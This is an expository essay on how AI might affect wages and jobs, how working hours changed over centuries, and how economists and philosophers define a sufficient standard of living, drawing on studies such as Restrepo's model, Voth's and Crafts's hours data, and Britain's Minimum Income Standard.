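Whether more artificial labour raises or lowers workers' total income depends on how easily it can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of artificial to human labour rises when human labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to artificial labour. In Edhan and Hellman's model, more artificial labour raises workers' total income if the elasticity is below one divided by physical capital's share of income, and lowers it if the elasticity is above that. If capital's share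 is a third, the threshold is three. Edhan and Hellman don't estimate the elasticity.

They also work out how many jobs would survive if a job disappears only when AI can do all of its core tasks. The table shows the results of their formula, with automation spread randomly across tasks, for jobs with one, five and ten core tasks.

| Share of tasks AI does | Jobs left, one core task | Jobs left, five core tasks | Jobs left, ten core tasks |
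|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Jobs with many tasks survive automation for a long time and then disappear quickly. A surviving job may need far fewer hours, since a person might be doing only one of its ten tasks, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of the amount of work. As automation nears completion, total labour income can fall towards zero because so few jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs stays level or rises.

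This result is worse for workers than Restrepo's, in which total wages never fall below their level before AI. The two differ in what they assume people can do after a machine has learned their job. Restrepo assumes people can keep doing it and earn what their work saves in computing costs. In Edhan and Hellman's formula, human labour counts only in tasks that AI does not yet do, and the economy cannot return to its old methods. Either assumption could be closer to reality. A translator can keep translating for a low fee, but probably nobody will pay someone to sort letters by hand beside a sorting machine.

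### What people would still want from people

Both models leave room for work that people prefer other people to do. Imas thinks this work will grow because, as machines make ordinary goods cheap, richer people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where the customer is partly paying for the human being, such as a nurse, a teacher or a live musician. He reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of a print made with AI's help by 21 per cent. He notes that the richest fifth of American households spend much more than the poorest on eating out, entertainment and education.

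Philip Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch, thinks the comparison between rich and poor is misleading. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, alongside Imas, he imagined an economist in Mongolia long ago who predicted that people would one day have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and would spend everything else on singers. People did become far richer, but they also invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects AI to speed up the invention of new things to buy. But he accepts that if people tired of machine-made goods fast enough, most of their spending would move to human services, however much the machines produced.

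This is Song's condition again, with people in place of land, and the evidence from computing is mixed. Patel mentions work by the economist Chad Jones which found that computing's share of spending fell even as the number of transistors rose more than a trillionfold. But Patel adds that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago, because better models have made each unit of computing more useful.

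Imas objects that singers are the wrong example. A doctor's job might survive if patients would pay extra for a person to give them the diagnosis, even if AI did everything else. Restrepo, by contrast, asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. They probably would not, but they might well want both doctors, and then the human doctor's working day would shrink to the part that only a person can do. Imas acknowledges that nobody has data on how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of work, and that labour's total share of income may fall.

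If he is right, cost disease returns for another reason. He considers this useful because it keeps people employed. But it would also limit how far a society could reduce its working hours, because machines can't save the hours of human attention that people buy for the sake of the attention itself.

### Work that is not needed and income that is not assured

The economists David Autor, Anton Korinek and Martha Gimbel debated AI and jobs in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026 (MIT, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026). MIT News quotes Autor as saying in the debate that technology also "creates new expertise and new work", and he did not expect human judgement, empathy and know-how to lose their economic value. Korinek has been more pessimistic elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes him as saying that if the quest for AGI succeeds, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution"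 that ends by rewarding workers. Gimbel, who is more concerned with the transition, told the Oman Observer in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that the pressing question was how painful the shock would be.

Autor and Korinek disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow. Autor does not dismiss the extreme case, and *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) includes the complete obsolescence of human labour among its scenarios. Human judgement could also keep its value, as Autor expects, and still earn a vanishing share of income. In Restrepo's model, the engineer keeps earning her $50 while the economy grows a hundredfold.

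*The economics of transformative AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that machines and knowledge multiplied much faster than people in the industrial age, and that the resulting scarcity of labour raised wages and drove two centuries of rising living standards. A technology that made human labour unnecessary would end that scarcity. Society could then produce everything it did before with less work, but people who had only their work to sell would have a weaker claim on what was produced.

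Whether the gains could make up for lost wages depends on how much cheaper the machines are. Suppose a firm replaces a worker on $100,000 a year with an AI system that uses $99,000 worth of chips and electricity. Output is the same and the worker's time is freed, but the firm saves only $1,000, far too little to replace her salary. If the system costs $1,000, the firm saves $99,000, nearly enough to replace it. Trammell thinks the first case is unlikely on a large scale, because technology able to replace so many people would probably also make output grow fast. Imas worries more about slow displacement, which might never look like an emergency. He says American telephone companies took about twenty years to automate their operators' work, and the operators found other jobs at lower pay.

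Even a large saving does not automatically reach displaced workers. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income out of the gains, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. In Song's model, sharing out only one asset can make its use less equal. For example, if two people value land and other things equally, and one has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and 20 per cent of the land while the other has the reverse, each ends up using half the land. If a reform gives them equal land but leaves their purchasing power unchanged, the first person's use rises to 65 per cent and the second's falls to 35 per cent.

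Thompson and colleagues also see a political obstacle. Restrepo assumes that people receive what their work adds to output, but if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they could rewrite the rules on who gets what. Workers who were no longer needed would then depend on transfers, and the people paying for those transfers would have the power to stop them.

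## What happened to working hours as countries grew richer

Productivity has been rising in the industrial countries for about two centuries. Boppart and Krusell set out to explain a steady fall in hours worked per person of a little under half a per cent a year, a rate that roughly halves hours in 150 years. That rate describes the long-run average well, but the path was much less steady. Hours probably rose for several centuries before they began to fall, and most of Britain's fall came in two bursts. In the United States, hours per worker have barely changed since about 1970.

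### Foragers and farmers

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins (1972) argued in *The Original Affluent Society* that work per head grew and leisure shrank as societies became more complex. In the reports he drew on, surviving hunter-gatherers, many of them living on land too poor for farming, spent an average of three to five hours a day per adult on food production. Sahlins called them affluent because they wanted little and could easily get it. If he was right, people do not always work less when they can produce more.

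He relied heavily on two small studies. *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (Kaplan, 2000) sets out the weaknesses of both. One covered Aboriginal groups in northern Australia in 1948. Its fullest data came from nine adults without children to feed, whom the researchers had recruited at a mission station and observed for eleven days. By the fifth day several of the men were so tired of traditional food that they walked off to buy flour and rice. In the other, Richard Lee followed a camp of !Kung in the Kalahari Desert for four weeks in 1964 and counted about 20 hours of hunting and gathering per adult per week. Lee later added toolmaking, cooking, fetching water and firewood, and other housework, which brought the total to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. He pointed out that people in industrial countries also do housework on top of their jobs, so the !Kung still worked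 less.

Not all of their spare time was leisure in the usual sense, either. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, rest in the shade from about ten in the morning until four because working in the sun could give them heatstroke. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung, found them very thin and often hungry. About half of !Kung children died in childhood. People there may have worked short hours because more work would have brought in little more food, rather than because they had enough.

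Later researchers counted all work, paid and unpaid, in the same way everywhere. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, used 45,019 observations from eight small societies in Africa, South America and Indonesia, where anthropologists had recorded what people were doing at random moments in the 1970s and 1980s. Men who did no work for the market worked about 45 to 47 hours a week, and men who worked only for the market worked an estimated 10 to 15 hours more. Women worked about 53 hours whichever kind of work they did. The pattern was similar when Bhui and colleagues added time diaries from fourteen industrial countries.

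Few people in the small societies worked mainly for the market, so the figure for fully commercial men is partly an extrapolation. The study also cannot show that markets caused the longer hours, since men who wanted more goods may have chosen both to trade more and to work more. The results partly support Sahlins. The Efe of central Africa, the group closest to living by foraging alone, worked less than all but one of the 22 populations. But most of the people with little or no market work still worked far more than three to five hours a day when housework and child care were included.

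Comparing different peoples mixes the effect of farming with the effects of climate and custom. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) reduced this problem by studying one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. Some Agta camps live by fishing, hunting and gathering, while others also work on their neighbours' rice farms. Four times a day, the researchers recorded what everyone in ten camps was doing. According to the University of Cambridge, they estimated that Agta who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside the camp, compared with 20 for foragers. Women in the camps that farmed most had half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged.

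The university attributes the difference largely to women leaving domestic tasks for the fields. But the paper found no significant fall in chores where people farmed more, so most of the women's extra hours seem to have come out of their leisure. Agta life also looks less easy once chores and child care are counted. Adults spent about 65 per cent of daylight on work of all kinds, or some 55 hours a week if daylight lasts twelve hours. Dyble and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about prehistory from these results, partly because the Agta trade about a quarter of their foraged food, mostly for rice, which gives them far more calories than eating that food would.

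### England's longer working year

Hours seem to have risen again as England industrialised. Historians have plenty of records of daily wages but few of how many days people worked, and many have assumed 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, estimated the number by comparing the pay of day labourers with that of workers on yearly contracts. Suppose a farm servant's yearly pay, including food and lodging, is worth 2,000 pence, and a day labourer earns 10 pence a day. If men can move freely between the two kinds of job, both should pay about the same over a year, so the labourer must be working about 200 days.

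Using 6,800 yearly payments, Humphries and Weisdorf found that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in medieval England to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Their estimate depends on how they valued food and lodging, and it assumes that workers could move freely between yearly and daily contracts. If servants accepted lower pay in return for job security, day labourers worked more days than estimated.

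Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, reached a similar result from a different source, the testimony of witnesses in criminal trials, who often told the court what they had been doing when they saw the crime. If 45 per cent of them were at work and people were awake for sixteen hours a day, the average comes to 7 hours 12 minutes of work a day, including days off. After correcting for crimes clustering at certain hours, Voth estimated that men worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. Most of the increase came from working more days, as Londoners stopped taking Mondays off.

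About nine in ten of these witnesses came from London, and the increase between 1760 and 1830 was likely between 138 and 1,422 hours. The rise is much more certain than its size. Voth also calculated that the value of the lost leisure cancelled out nearly all the gain in consumption per head over those seventy years. The historian Jan de Vries suggested that people chose to work more because there were more things to buy. But Humphries and Weisdorf also mention changes in the law, more dependants to feed and better diets that let people work harder, and their figures cannot separate these causes.

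Because working hours had risen first, their long fall started from an unusually high point. Crafts reports that British workers averaged 2,926 hours a year in 1911 and 2,405 in 1921. If Voth's estimate for 1760 is right, hours did not return to their 1760 level until around the First World War, after a century and a half of industrial growth.

### How hours fell

From 1881 to 2011, annual hours per British worker fell from 2,994 to 1,641, or 0.46 per cent a year. This is very close to the rate in Boppart and Krusell, though they count hours per person, including people without jobs. The decline looks much less regular when the figures from Crafts are split into periods.

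| Period | Change in output per person | Change in hours per worker | Annual hours at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–1911 | +28% | −2% | 2,926 |
| 1911–1921 | −6% | −18% | 2,405 |
| 1921–1951 | +55% | −9% | 2,193 |
| 1951–1981 | +105% | −20% | 1,749 |
| 1981–2011 | +76% | −6% | 1,641 |

About seven-tenths of the total fall in working hours came in 1911–1921 and 1951–1981. Output per person doubled in the second period, which fits the idea that people choose to work less as they get richer. But in the first, hours dropped by nearly a fifth while output per person went down. Rising incomes may explain why hours fell over the century, but they cannot explain the timing.

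American hours fell more smoothly until they stopped falling. Friedman gives a full-time week of 69 hours in 1830, 47 hours in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980. Boppart and Krusell treat the whole period since the Second World War as an American exception to the decline in hours, although the week was still shrinking for part of it. The two accounts are consistent because they measure different things. Each worker's week got shorter until 1970, but paid hours per person did not fall because more women took paid jobs.

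Working hours now differ widely among rich countries. By Dean Baker's figures, the average American worker works 470 more hours a year than the average German worker, or nearly twelve 40-hour weeks. France has a legal standard week of 35 hours, and its average week is also about 35 hours, according to The Roots of Progress. Averages per worker fall when more people work part-time, so the gap between full-time workers in two countries can be smaller than the averages imply. Even so, countries with similar technology do very different amounts of paid work, which suggests that productivity alone doesn't determine hours.

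### Unpaid work

Paid hours can fall while total work barely changes, as the American figures for 1930 and 1970 show. Between those years, washing machines and vacuum cleaners spread through homes and productivity in paid work rose greatly, but women's total work fell only from 56.0 to 54.8 hours a week.

These totals are close to the roughly 54 hours a week that Bhui and colleagues found for women in societies of every kind. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because researchers draw the line between work and leisure in different places, especially for child care. Even so, it is evidence against the simple view that better tools free people from work. When either paid work or household work took less time, people spent some of the time saved on the other. Across the societies that Bhui and colleagues compared, men's total work rose to match women's as paid work became dominant, while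 women's stayed the same.

The same researchers note that paid hours in industrial countries have fallen over the past century. Total work may therefore follow an inverted U, rising as people enter the market and falling later as they get richer. Their data come from a single survey of each society, so they cannot track the later decline.

### A lifetime of work

Weekly and yearly working hours leave out the years when people do not work. Crafts calculated the remaining waking hours that a British man aged 20 could expect, and divided them between paid work and everything else. He used the death rates, retirement patterns and working hours of each year he studied, and allowed eight hours a day for sleep. On these assumptions, a 20-year-old could expect 4.66 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.37 years in 2011.

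To compare this with Keynes, Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have assumed about old age. Experts in the 1930s expected deaths among the young and middle-aged to keep falling for about thirty years and then level off, with no improvement for people over 70. Crafts therefore combined a fifteen-hour week with the life expectancy of 1961 and retirement for everyone at 65.

| Expected hours from age 20 | Paid work | Leisure and unpaid work | All waking hours |
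|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 102,577 | 172,675 | 275,252 |
| 2011 | 70,612 | 276,522 | 347,134 |
| Keynes's forecast, on these assumptions | 39,673 | 260,280 | 299,953 |

Time away from paid work rose by 60 per cent, compared with about 51 per cent in a version of Keynes's forecast, and Crafts concludes that the outcome beat Keynes's expectations. Measured by the week, however, men's free time rose by only 23 per cent, compared with the 48 per cent implied by the same forecast.

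The table also shows that a man in 2011 had about 103,800 more lifetime hours away from paid work than a man in 1931. Some 71,900 of these were extra waking hours because his life expectancy was higher, and only about 32,000 came from doing less paid work. Lifetime paid work fell by 31 per cent, while Keynes's forecast implied a fall of 61 per cent. Counting over a lifetime therefore supports Keynes's forecast of free time, but his forecast of working time remains almost as wrong as before. Working time is the relevant measure of whether productivity reduces labour.

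The count also overstates the gain in free time. A man who was 20 in 1931 could expect 4.66 years of retirement at the death rates of the time, but those rates fell and men his age averaged 9.84 years. Time away from paid work includes housework, which British men may be doing more of, as American men did. On the other hand, the count starts at age 20, so it leaves out the end of child labour and the spread of longer schooling, which The Roots of Progress includes among the ways working lives have shrunk.

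Free time at 75 may be worth less than free time at 35. If an hour in retirement counts for half, Crafts finds that the 2011 total falls below Keynes's forecast with retirement at 65. He thinks this discount is too harsh, since British people report being more satisfied with their lives at 65 or 70 than at any earlier adult age. But people who are satisfied in old age might still have preferred to trade some years of retirement for shorter weeks while their children were young.

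Longer retirement also helps to explain why the working week stayed long, because people have to save enough during their working years to live on afterwards. In an example from Crafts, a man with a pension of two-thirds of his final salary goes half-time at 55 and retires at 65. He loses five years' full pay in wages, and then a third of his full pay for every year he draws the pension. His total loss is 8.8 years' pay at the life expectancy of 1931 and 11 years' pay at that of 2011. Longer lives therefore make it more expensive to cut back in middle age, and since 1931 British men have taken most of their additional free time in retirement.

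### Why American hours stalled

Friedman rejects explanations that would have worked gradually, because the American week stopped shrinking quite suddenly. He doubts that custom kept people working forty hours, since it had not stopped the week from falling from nearly 70 hours before. People may mind work less because it became less unpleasant as they left farming, but that shift was also far advanced before the 1970s. Farmers and farm labourers made up nearly half of American workers in 1870 and are about 1 per cent now. He finds only uneven evidence that people came to depend on their workplaces for company. New things to buy could have kept people working only if variety began to grow faster around 1970, and he knows of nobody who has argued that it did.

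Pay did change at about the right time. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory American workers outside farming and government rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but was $20.13 in 2013. Workers whose hourly pay does not grow have no gains to take as free time, so we should not expect their hours to fall.

Median family income did rise a little until 2007, and families might have used some of that to work less. Friedman thinks part of the difference comes from habit, comparison with others, and goods that become necessary once most people own them. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and someone without a phone today is cut off from ordinary life. A car was a luxury until Americans built cities that were hard to live in without one.

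Stella's comparison of pay with output shows that pay has lagged far behind since 1973. Between 1950 and 1973, output per hour in American business rose by 81 per cent, and the purchasing power of an hour's pay for private-sector employees who are not managers or supervisors rose by 66 per cent. Output per hour has kept rising since then, but an hour of these workers' pay buys only 19 per cent more than it did in 1973. They would now need to work 34 hours to buy what 40 hours' pay bought in 1973, although producing the same amount now takes only 16 hours.

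She calculated the productivity half of this comparison from national accounts tables rather than taking it from an official series. It implies growth of 1.8 per cent a year since 1973, well below the 2.6 per cent she finds for 1950 to 1973, so it does not depend on unusually fast progress. Her pay estimate is more favourable than the wage figures in Friedman, which fall by 5 per cent between 1973 and 2013 and would put the worker's week at 42 hours instead of 34. Her estimate also covers later years, and she leaves housing out of the prices she uses, which makes pay look better if housing costs have risen faster than other prices. In both sources, ordinary pay grew far more slowly than output per hour.

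Stella attributes about a fifth of the 18-hour gap between 16 and 34 hours to a larger share of income going to owners, and two-fifths to faster pay growth for the best-paid workers. The remaining two-fifths combines differences in prices, job benefits and definitions that she cannot separate, so about seven of the 18 hours may partly reflect differences in measurement.

Boppart and Krusell infer from other rich countries how much people cut their hours as pay rises, which allows a rough test of this explanation. At that rate, a 19 per cent rise in hourly pay would shorten a 40-hour week only to about 38.4 hours. If pay had grown to two and a half times its starting level, as output per hour did, the week would have shortened to about 32 hours. The actual American week of 38 or 39 hours is what one would expect if workers had received little of the gain.

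The explanation has two weak points. First, inequality widened in practically all rich countries, as Friedman himself says, yet hours per British worker fell by a further 10 per cent between 1971 and 2011. Something else, such as union strength or holiday law, must have affected how much of the gain workers could take as time. Second, the better-paid half of the workforce is even harder to explain. Americans whose pay did rise quickly should have shortened their weeks, but Richard Freeman found that the best-paid now work the longest hours. Slow pay growth can explain why a cashier still works forty hours, but competition for promotion is a more likely reason for a lawyer to work sixty.

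## How "enough" is defined

Whether someone works more hours than necessary depends on the standard of living those hours are meant to provide. People have tried to set that standard by working out what every human being needs, by having members of the public agree on a budget, by arguing philosophically about the good life, and by asking people how much they want and how happy they are.

Any such standard faces the same two objections as Keynes's, that wants have no natural limit and that what a society regards as a decent minimum rises with average income. Working time depends heavily on how fast the minimum rises. Suppose supplying the minimum takes 20 hours of work a week per adult, and output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year. After fifty years, an unchanged minimum would take 7.4 hours a week. A minimum that grew by 1 per cent a year would take 12.2 hours, and one that grew by 2 per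 cent would still take 20.

### Needs that everyone has

Len Doyal and Ian Gough define needs in terms of serious harm in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), an account Gough restates in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard* (2023). They say people need something if going without it would seriously hamper their pursuit of a good life, whatever they take that to be. Because this test doesn't depend on anyone's particular goals, Doyal and Gough think people everywhere have the same needs, which are health and enough autonomy to make choices, reflect on them and take part in society.

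Doyal and Gough call the goods, services and relationships that meet a need "satisfiers". Satisfiers vary from place to place, but Doyal and Gough list eleven things they must provide in any culture, including clean water, safe work, health care, education, close relationships and security in childhood. They want experts and the people concerned to choose the satisfiers together, combining experts' knowledge of nutrition and disease with ordinary people's knowledge of what their own daily lives require.

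Gough argues that needs can be fully met even if wants are unlimited. More food or living space improves health up to a point, and then the benefit levels off. Meeting one need also can't make up for another going unmet, since more schooling doesn't help someone who is ill from lack of vitamin C. The levelling off is easier to believe for calories than for medical care, which some of Keynes's critics thought people could need without limit.

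Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, turned this theory into a list of material requirements for the whole world. Each item must help to meet a basic need and must not stop anyone else from meeting theirs. It must also be either the only way of meeting some need or the way that an overwhelming majority of people prefer wherever they can get it. No single diet qualifies, so the list specifies nutrients and lets each country choose the foods. Alcohol would not qualify however many people wanted it, because it damages health.

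| Item | Minimum | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 30 square metres for up to three people, plus 10 for each further person | Official minimums in Taiwan and Korea, and actual homes in India and China |
| Water | 50 litres per person a day | An estimate of what people need for washing and hygiene |
| Schooling | Nine years | The lower end of what most countries make compulsory |
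| Health care | About $450 to $700 per person a year, adjusted for local prices | What the more efficient health systems spend to reach life expectancies above 65 to 74 years |
| Refrigerator | About 100 litres per household | Nearly universal ownership among households that can afford one |
| Washing machines | Shared, with the number left to each country | Washing everything by hand is exhausting |

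Households also get solid walls and a roof, a toilet, a clean stove, heating or cooling where the climate requires it, a phone, and a television or computer. Everyone should have access to public transport, though not necessarily a car.

Rao and Min's health figure addresses the worry about medical care. They say there is no principled way to decide how long a life should be, and that people will always want to live longer, so they looked for the point where extra money stops making much difference. Across countries, higher health spending goes with longer lives mainly where life expectancy is between about 70 and 75, and adds little above that range. This is a reasonable stopping point for a national budget, but it would not persuade a patient whose treatment falls outside it, and life expectancy doesn't measure pain or disability.

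Under the rule about overwhelming preference, some wants count as needs. Rao and Min concede that people in cities with daily markets may not strictly need a refrigerator, but they include it because more than 90 per cent, or close to it, of urban households above a certain income in China, India, Brazil and South Africa own one. By that rule, anything that nearly everyone comes to own could join the list. They accept this, and describe the list as a product of current technology and norms. Phones and internet access are on it partly because new media displace old ones, leaving people who stay with newspapers less informed than their neighbours.

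A 2020 version of the list, by Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues including Rao, extends schooling from nine years to the whole period from age 5 to 19. The researchers had changed their judgement of what meets human needs in those three years, though the needs themselves were the same. Rao and Min also say that people in very unequal societies may be entitled to more than the list provides, so the list does not settle what counts as relative poverty.

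### A budget the public agrees on

Members of the public in Britain have been defining a minimum standard of living since 2008. Researchers at Loughborough University publish the results as the Minimum Income Standard, most recently in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). The first groups' definition included food, clothes and shelter, as well as the opportunities and choices people need to take part in society.

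More than 160 groups have taken part. Each usually has six to eight people from mixed backgrounds, all from the kind of household they are discussing, such as pensioners or parents. Participants imagine walking around the home of an invented person, rather than listing their own needs, and agree on what that person must have, how good it should be, how long it should last and where to buy it. A nutritionist checks the food, other experts work out the fuel needed, later groups go over the list, and the researchers price it. Every four years, new groups draw up a new list. Two years later, other groups review it and can change an item only if they give a clear reason and reach agreement.

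The resulting budget is modest but well above subsistence. For a single working-age adult, it covers a one-bedroom flat, a bus pass, a smartphone, a basic laptop, three paid leisure activities a week, one meal out a month and a holiday in Britain. For families with children, it also covers a second-hand car. In 2026 a single adult had to earn £31,500 a year to afford this, and a couple with two children had to earn £77,400 between them.

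The 2026 groups added a £5.99-a-month streaming service with adverts to the budget for working-age adults without children. A woman in Norwich argued that people talk about the programmes, and said she had felt left out because she had not seen *Stranger Things*. Pensioners gained £200 a year, which younger adults already had, for services such as physiotherapy and counselling while they wait for National Health Service treatment. Several groups raised the budget for takeaways to cover delivery fees. The largest change was that all groups now assume people rent privately, because they no longer think a household could get social housing in a reasonable time.

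This method keeps out wants better than an ordinary survey would, because people have to convince strangers that an invented person needs something. It doesn't stop the minimum from rising with everyone else's way of life, and it isn't meant to. If taking part in society means having seen what other people have seen, the minimum must change with what they watch. For this reason, Rao and Min doubt that such budgets can apply outside the country where they were made. They mention that people in the British groups, especially young people, counted vacuum cleaners and irons as essential for looking tidy in front of visitors.

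The budgets do not always grow in real terms. Without rent and childcare, they rose by 2.1 to 2.3 per cent in 2026 for three of the four example households, less than general inflation of 2.8 per cent. Cheaper fuel and more efficient boilers explain part of the slower rise. For families, the main reason is that landlords now supply the carpets, so their cost has moved into the rent, which these figures exclude. Pensioner couples' budgets rose by 4.9 per cent. One year's figures are weak evidence of a long-run trend.

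A rising budget also doesn't necessarily mean that a society has to work more. A single pensioner's budget is now about £5,000 a year higher than it would be in social housing, for a flat that is no better and probably harder to heat. The groups still thought social housing was good enough. Most of the extra money is rent, and housing the pensioner takes no more labour. The standard measures what one household must pay at today's prices, so estimating how much work "enough" requires means looking at what the money buys.

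Part of the budget also covers the costs of working. A lone parent with one pre-school child and one at primary school needs £1,138 a week, including £272 for childcare, because the groups wanted parents to be able to work full-time. They allowed ten hours of nursery a day, five days a week, for pre-school children. If the full-time week were shorter, the minimum would include less paid childcare, although someone would still have to look after the children.

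### Basic goods

The best-known philosophical answer to the question Keynes left open is *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), by his biographer Robert Skidelsky and Robert's son Edward, a philosopher. They agree with the critics that wants have no limit, because people compare themselves with others, a habit the Skidelskys think capitalism intensifies. They therefore define "enough" by what wealth is for rather than by when people stop wanting more, and argue that people no longer have reason to pursue wealth once they have what a good life requires.

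Robert and Edward Skidelsky name seven "basic goods": health, security, respect, personality, harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. By personality they mean the freedom to shape one's life according to one's own plans, with some private space to do it in. Each good has to pass four tests. It must belong to the good life in general, not just one culture's idea of it; it must be good in itself; it must not be part of another good; and lacking it must be a serious loss. Food fails because people need it for health, and money fails because it is only a means to other things.

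The Skidelskys define leisure as activity that people do for its own sake, so an exhausted evening in front of the television barely counts. Because they include leisure in their list of basic goods, a society that met every material need with a sixty-hour week would not yet have enough by their definition. Rao and Min treat free time mostly as what remains after a society has supplied the necessities, although they do count hours spent carrying water and washing by hand as a harm.

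Robert and Edward Skidelsky claimed in *How Much Is Enough?* that Britain had no more of the basic goods, such as health, respect and friendship, than in 1974, although income per head had roughly doubled. The claim depends heavily on which statistics are used to measure each good, and the rise in life expectancy is evidence against it. The requirements for most of these goods change little as incomes rise. Friendship, for example, doesn't become more expensive when the neighbours get richer. Respect is the exception, because clothes or a home that were respectable in 1930 might embarrass their owner now.

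The Skidelskys base their list of basic goods on argument and on what they take to be wide agreement among moral traditions. A critic can fairly ask why anyone who prefers money to friendship should accept it. They reply that a state can make the good life easier to choose without forcing anyone into it, and that every state already favours some ways of living over others.

Other philosophers have disagreed about whether inequality matters once everyone has enough. According to Gough, Harry Frankfurt held in 1987 that inequality above that level has no moral importance. Paula Casal replied that no threshold can be both low enough that people below it have an urgent claim to reach it and high enough that nothing above it matters, as Frankfurt's view requires. The Minimum Income Standard illustrates the difficulty, since few people would say that a Briton with a bus pass and one meal out a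 month has no complaint if others own several houses, particularly if those purchases push up the rent.

### What people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. They used a lottery so that thoughts of long hours or risky investments would not affect the answers (Bain 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life*). The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every prize had the same odds, so anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the largest.

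Only 8 to 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, took the top prize. They tended to be younger and to live in cities. In 86 per cent of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. A country's economic development made no difference to how common unlimited wants were, which is some evidence against the idea that wants simply grow with wealth.

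The sums are still large. Quartz reports the researchers' calculation that $1 million is $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78. By the same calculation, $10 million is $250,000 a year, several times what a single Briton has to earn to reach the Minimum Income Standard. Since the choices rose in steps of ten, someone who wanted $2 million had to choose either $1 million or $10 million. People also answered as if they alone would win. If everyone around them had $10 million too, the houses they had in mind would cost far more, and they might want a bigger prize. Most people in the survey could name a finite sum, but that doesn't show that a whole society would be content with it.

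Another way to find a limit is to look for the income at which people stop getting happier. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton seemed to have found one in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). They used more than 450,000 answers from a daily American survey in 2008 and 2009, according to Princeton University's *Higher income improves life rating but not emotional well-being* (2010). The richer people were, the better they rated their lives as a whole. Their day-to-day feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

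*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) disputed this plateau. Killingsworth used over a million reports from Americans about how they felt at that moment, whereas Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. He found that well-being rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it, so an increase from $100,000 to $200,000 was associated with the same improvement as an increase from $50,000 to $100,000.

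The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) concluded that happiness plateaus only among the least happy fifth of people. For them, according to Knowledge at Wharton, it stops rising at an income of about $100,000. For people in the middle it rises steadily with income, and for the happiest it rises faster above $100,000 than below. Killingsworth and colleagues attribute the 2010 result to a ceiling effect, because the older questions did not distinguish moderately happy people from very happy ones.

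So happiness data don't provide a figure for "enough", at least among Americans, and Kahneman's $75,000 should not serve as one. Researchers still disagree about the rest of the world. Jebb and colleagues found a worldwide satiation point in the Gallup World Poll, while *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* argues that well-being keeps rising with income. A continued rise would show only that more money goes with feeling somewhat better, by less for each extra dollar, and not that needs are endless. Someone who gives up evenings and weekends to earn a second $100,000 may lose more happiness than the money adds.

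Comparing people within one country also can't separate the benefit of having more from the benefit of having more than others, which growth cannot spread to everyone. *Economic development and emotional well-being* follows the same 33 European countries over time and finds that people's everyday feelings tended to be better when their country was more prosperous. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from having more than others, though the researchers do not claim that prosperity caused the improvement.

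### Lists that change, floors and ceilings

The list of necessary items can stay finite even if the items keep changing, because, in Gough's terms, the needs stay the same while their satisfiers change. People have always needed to keep in touch with each other, and a phone now does what letters and visits used to do. A new item often replaces an old one, and it may take less labour to supply. The woman from Norwich compared a month of streaming with a pint, which costs about the same. Other changes add to the list, such as more years of school, or a car for families who cannot manage with public transport. Necessary labour falls if productivity in making these things rises faster than the list grows, but the idea of a social minimum does not determine which will be faster.

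Governments can also reduce what people need to buy. Britain's Minimum Income Standard includes a car for families with children, partly because buses don't go where the children's activities are. It doesn't include one for pensioners in the same towns because they travel free by bus.

Gough wants a ceiling on consumption as well as a floor. He defines sufficiency as the space between them, where everyone has the necessities and may have ordinary comforts too, but nobody has luxuries that could not be extended to everyone. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has also argued for an upper limit, in her case on wealth, because great fortunes distort democracy and the money could meet urgent needs. With a ceiling, people's endless wants would matter less, since those at the top could not act on them. Further gains in productivity could then go into free time, cleaner production or raising people to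 the floor.

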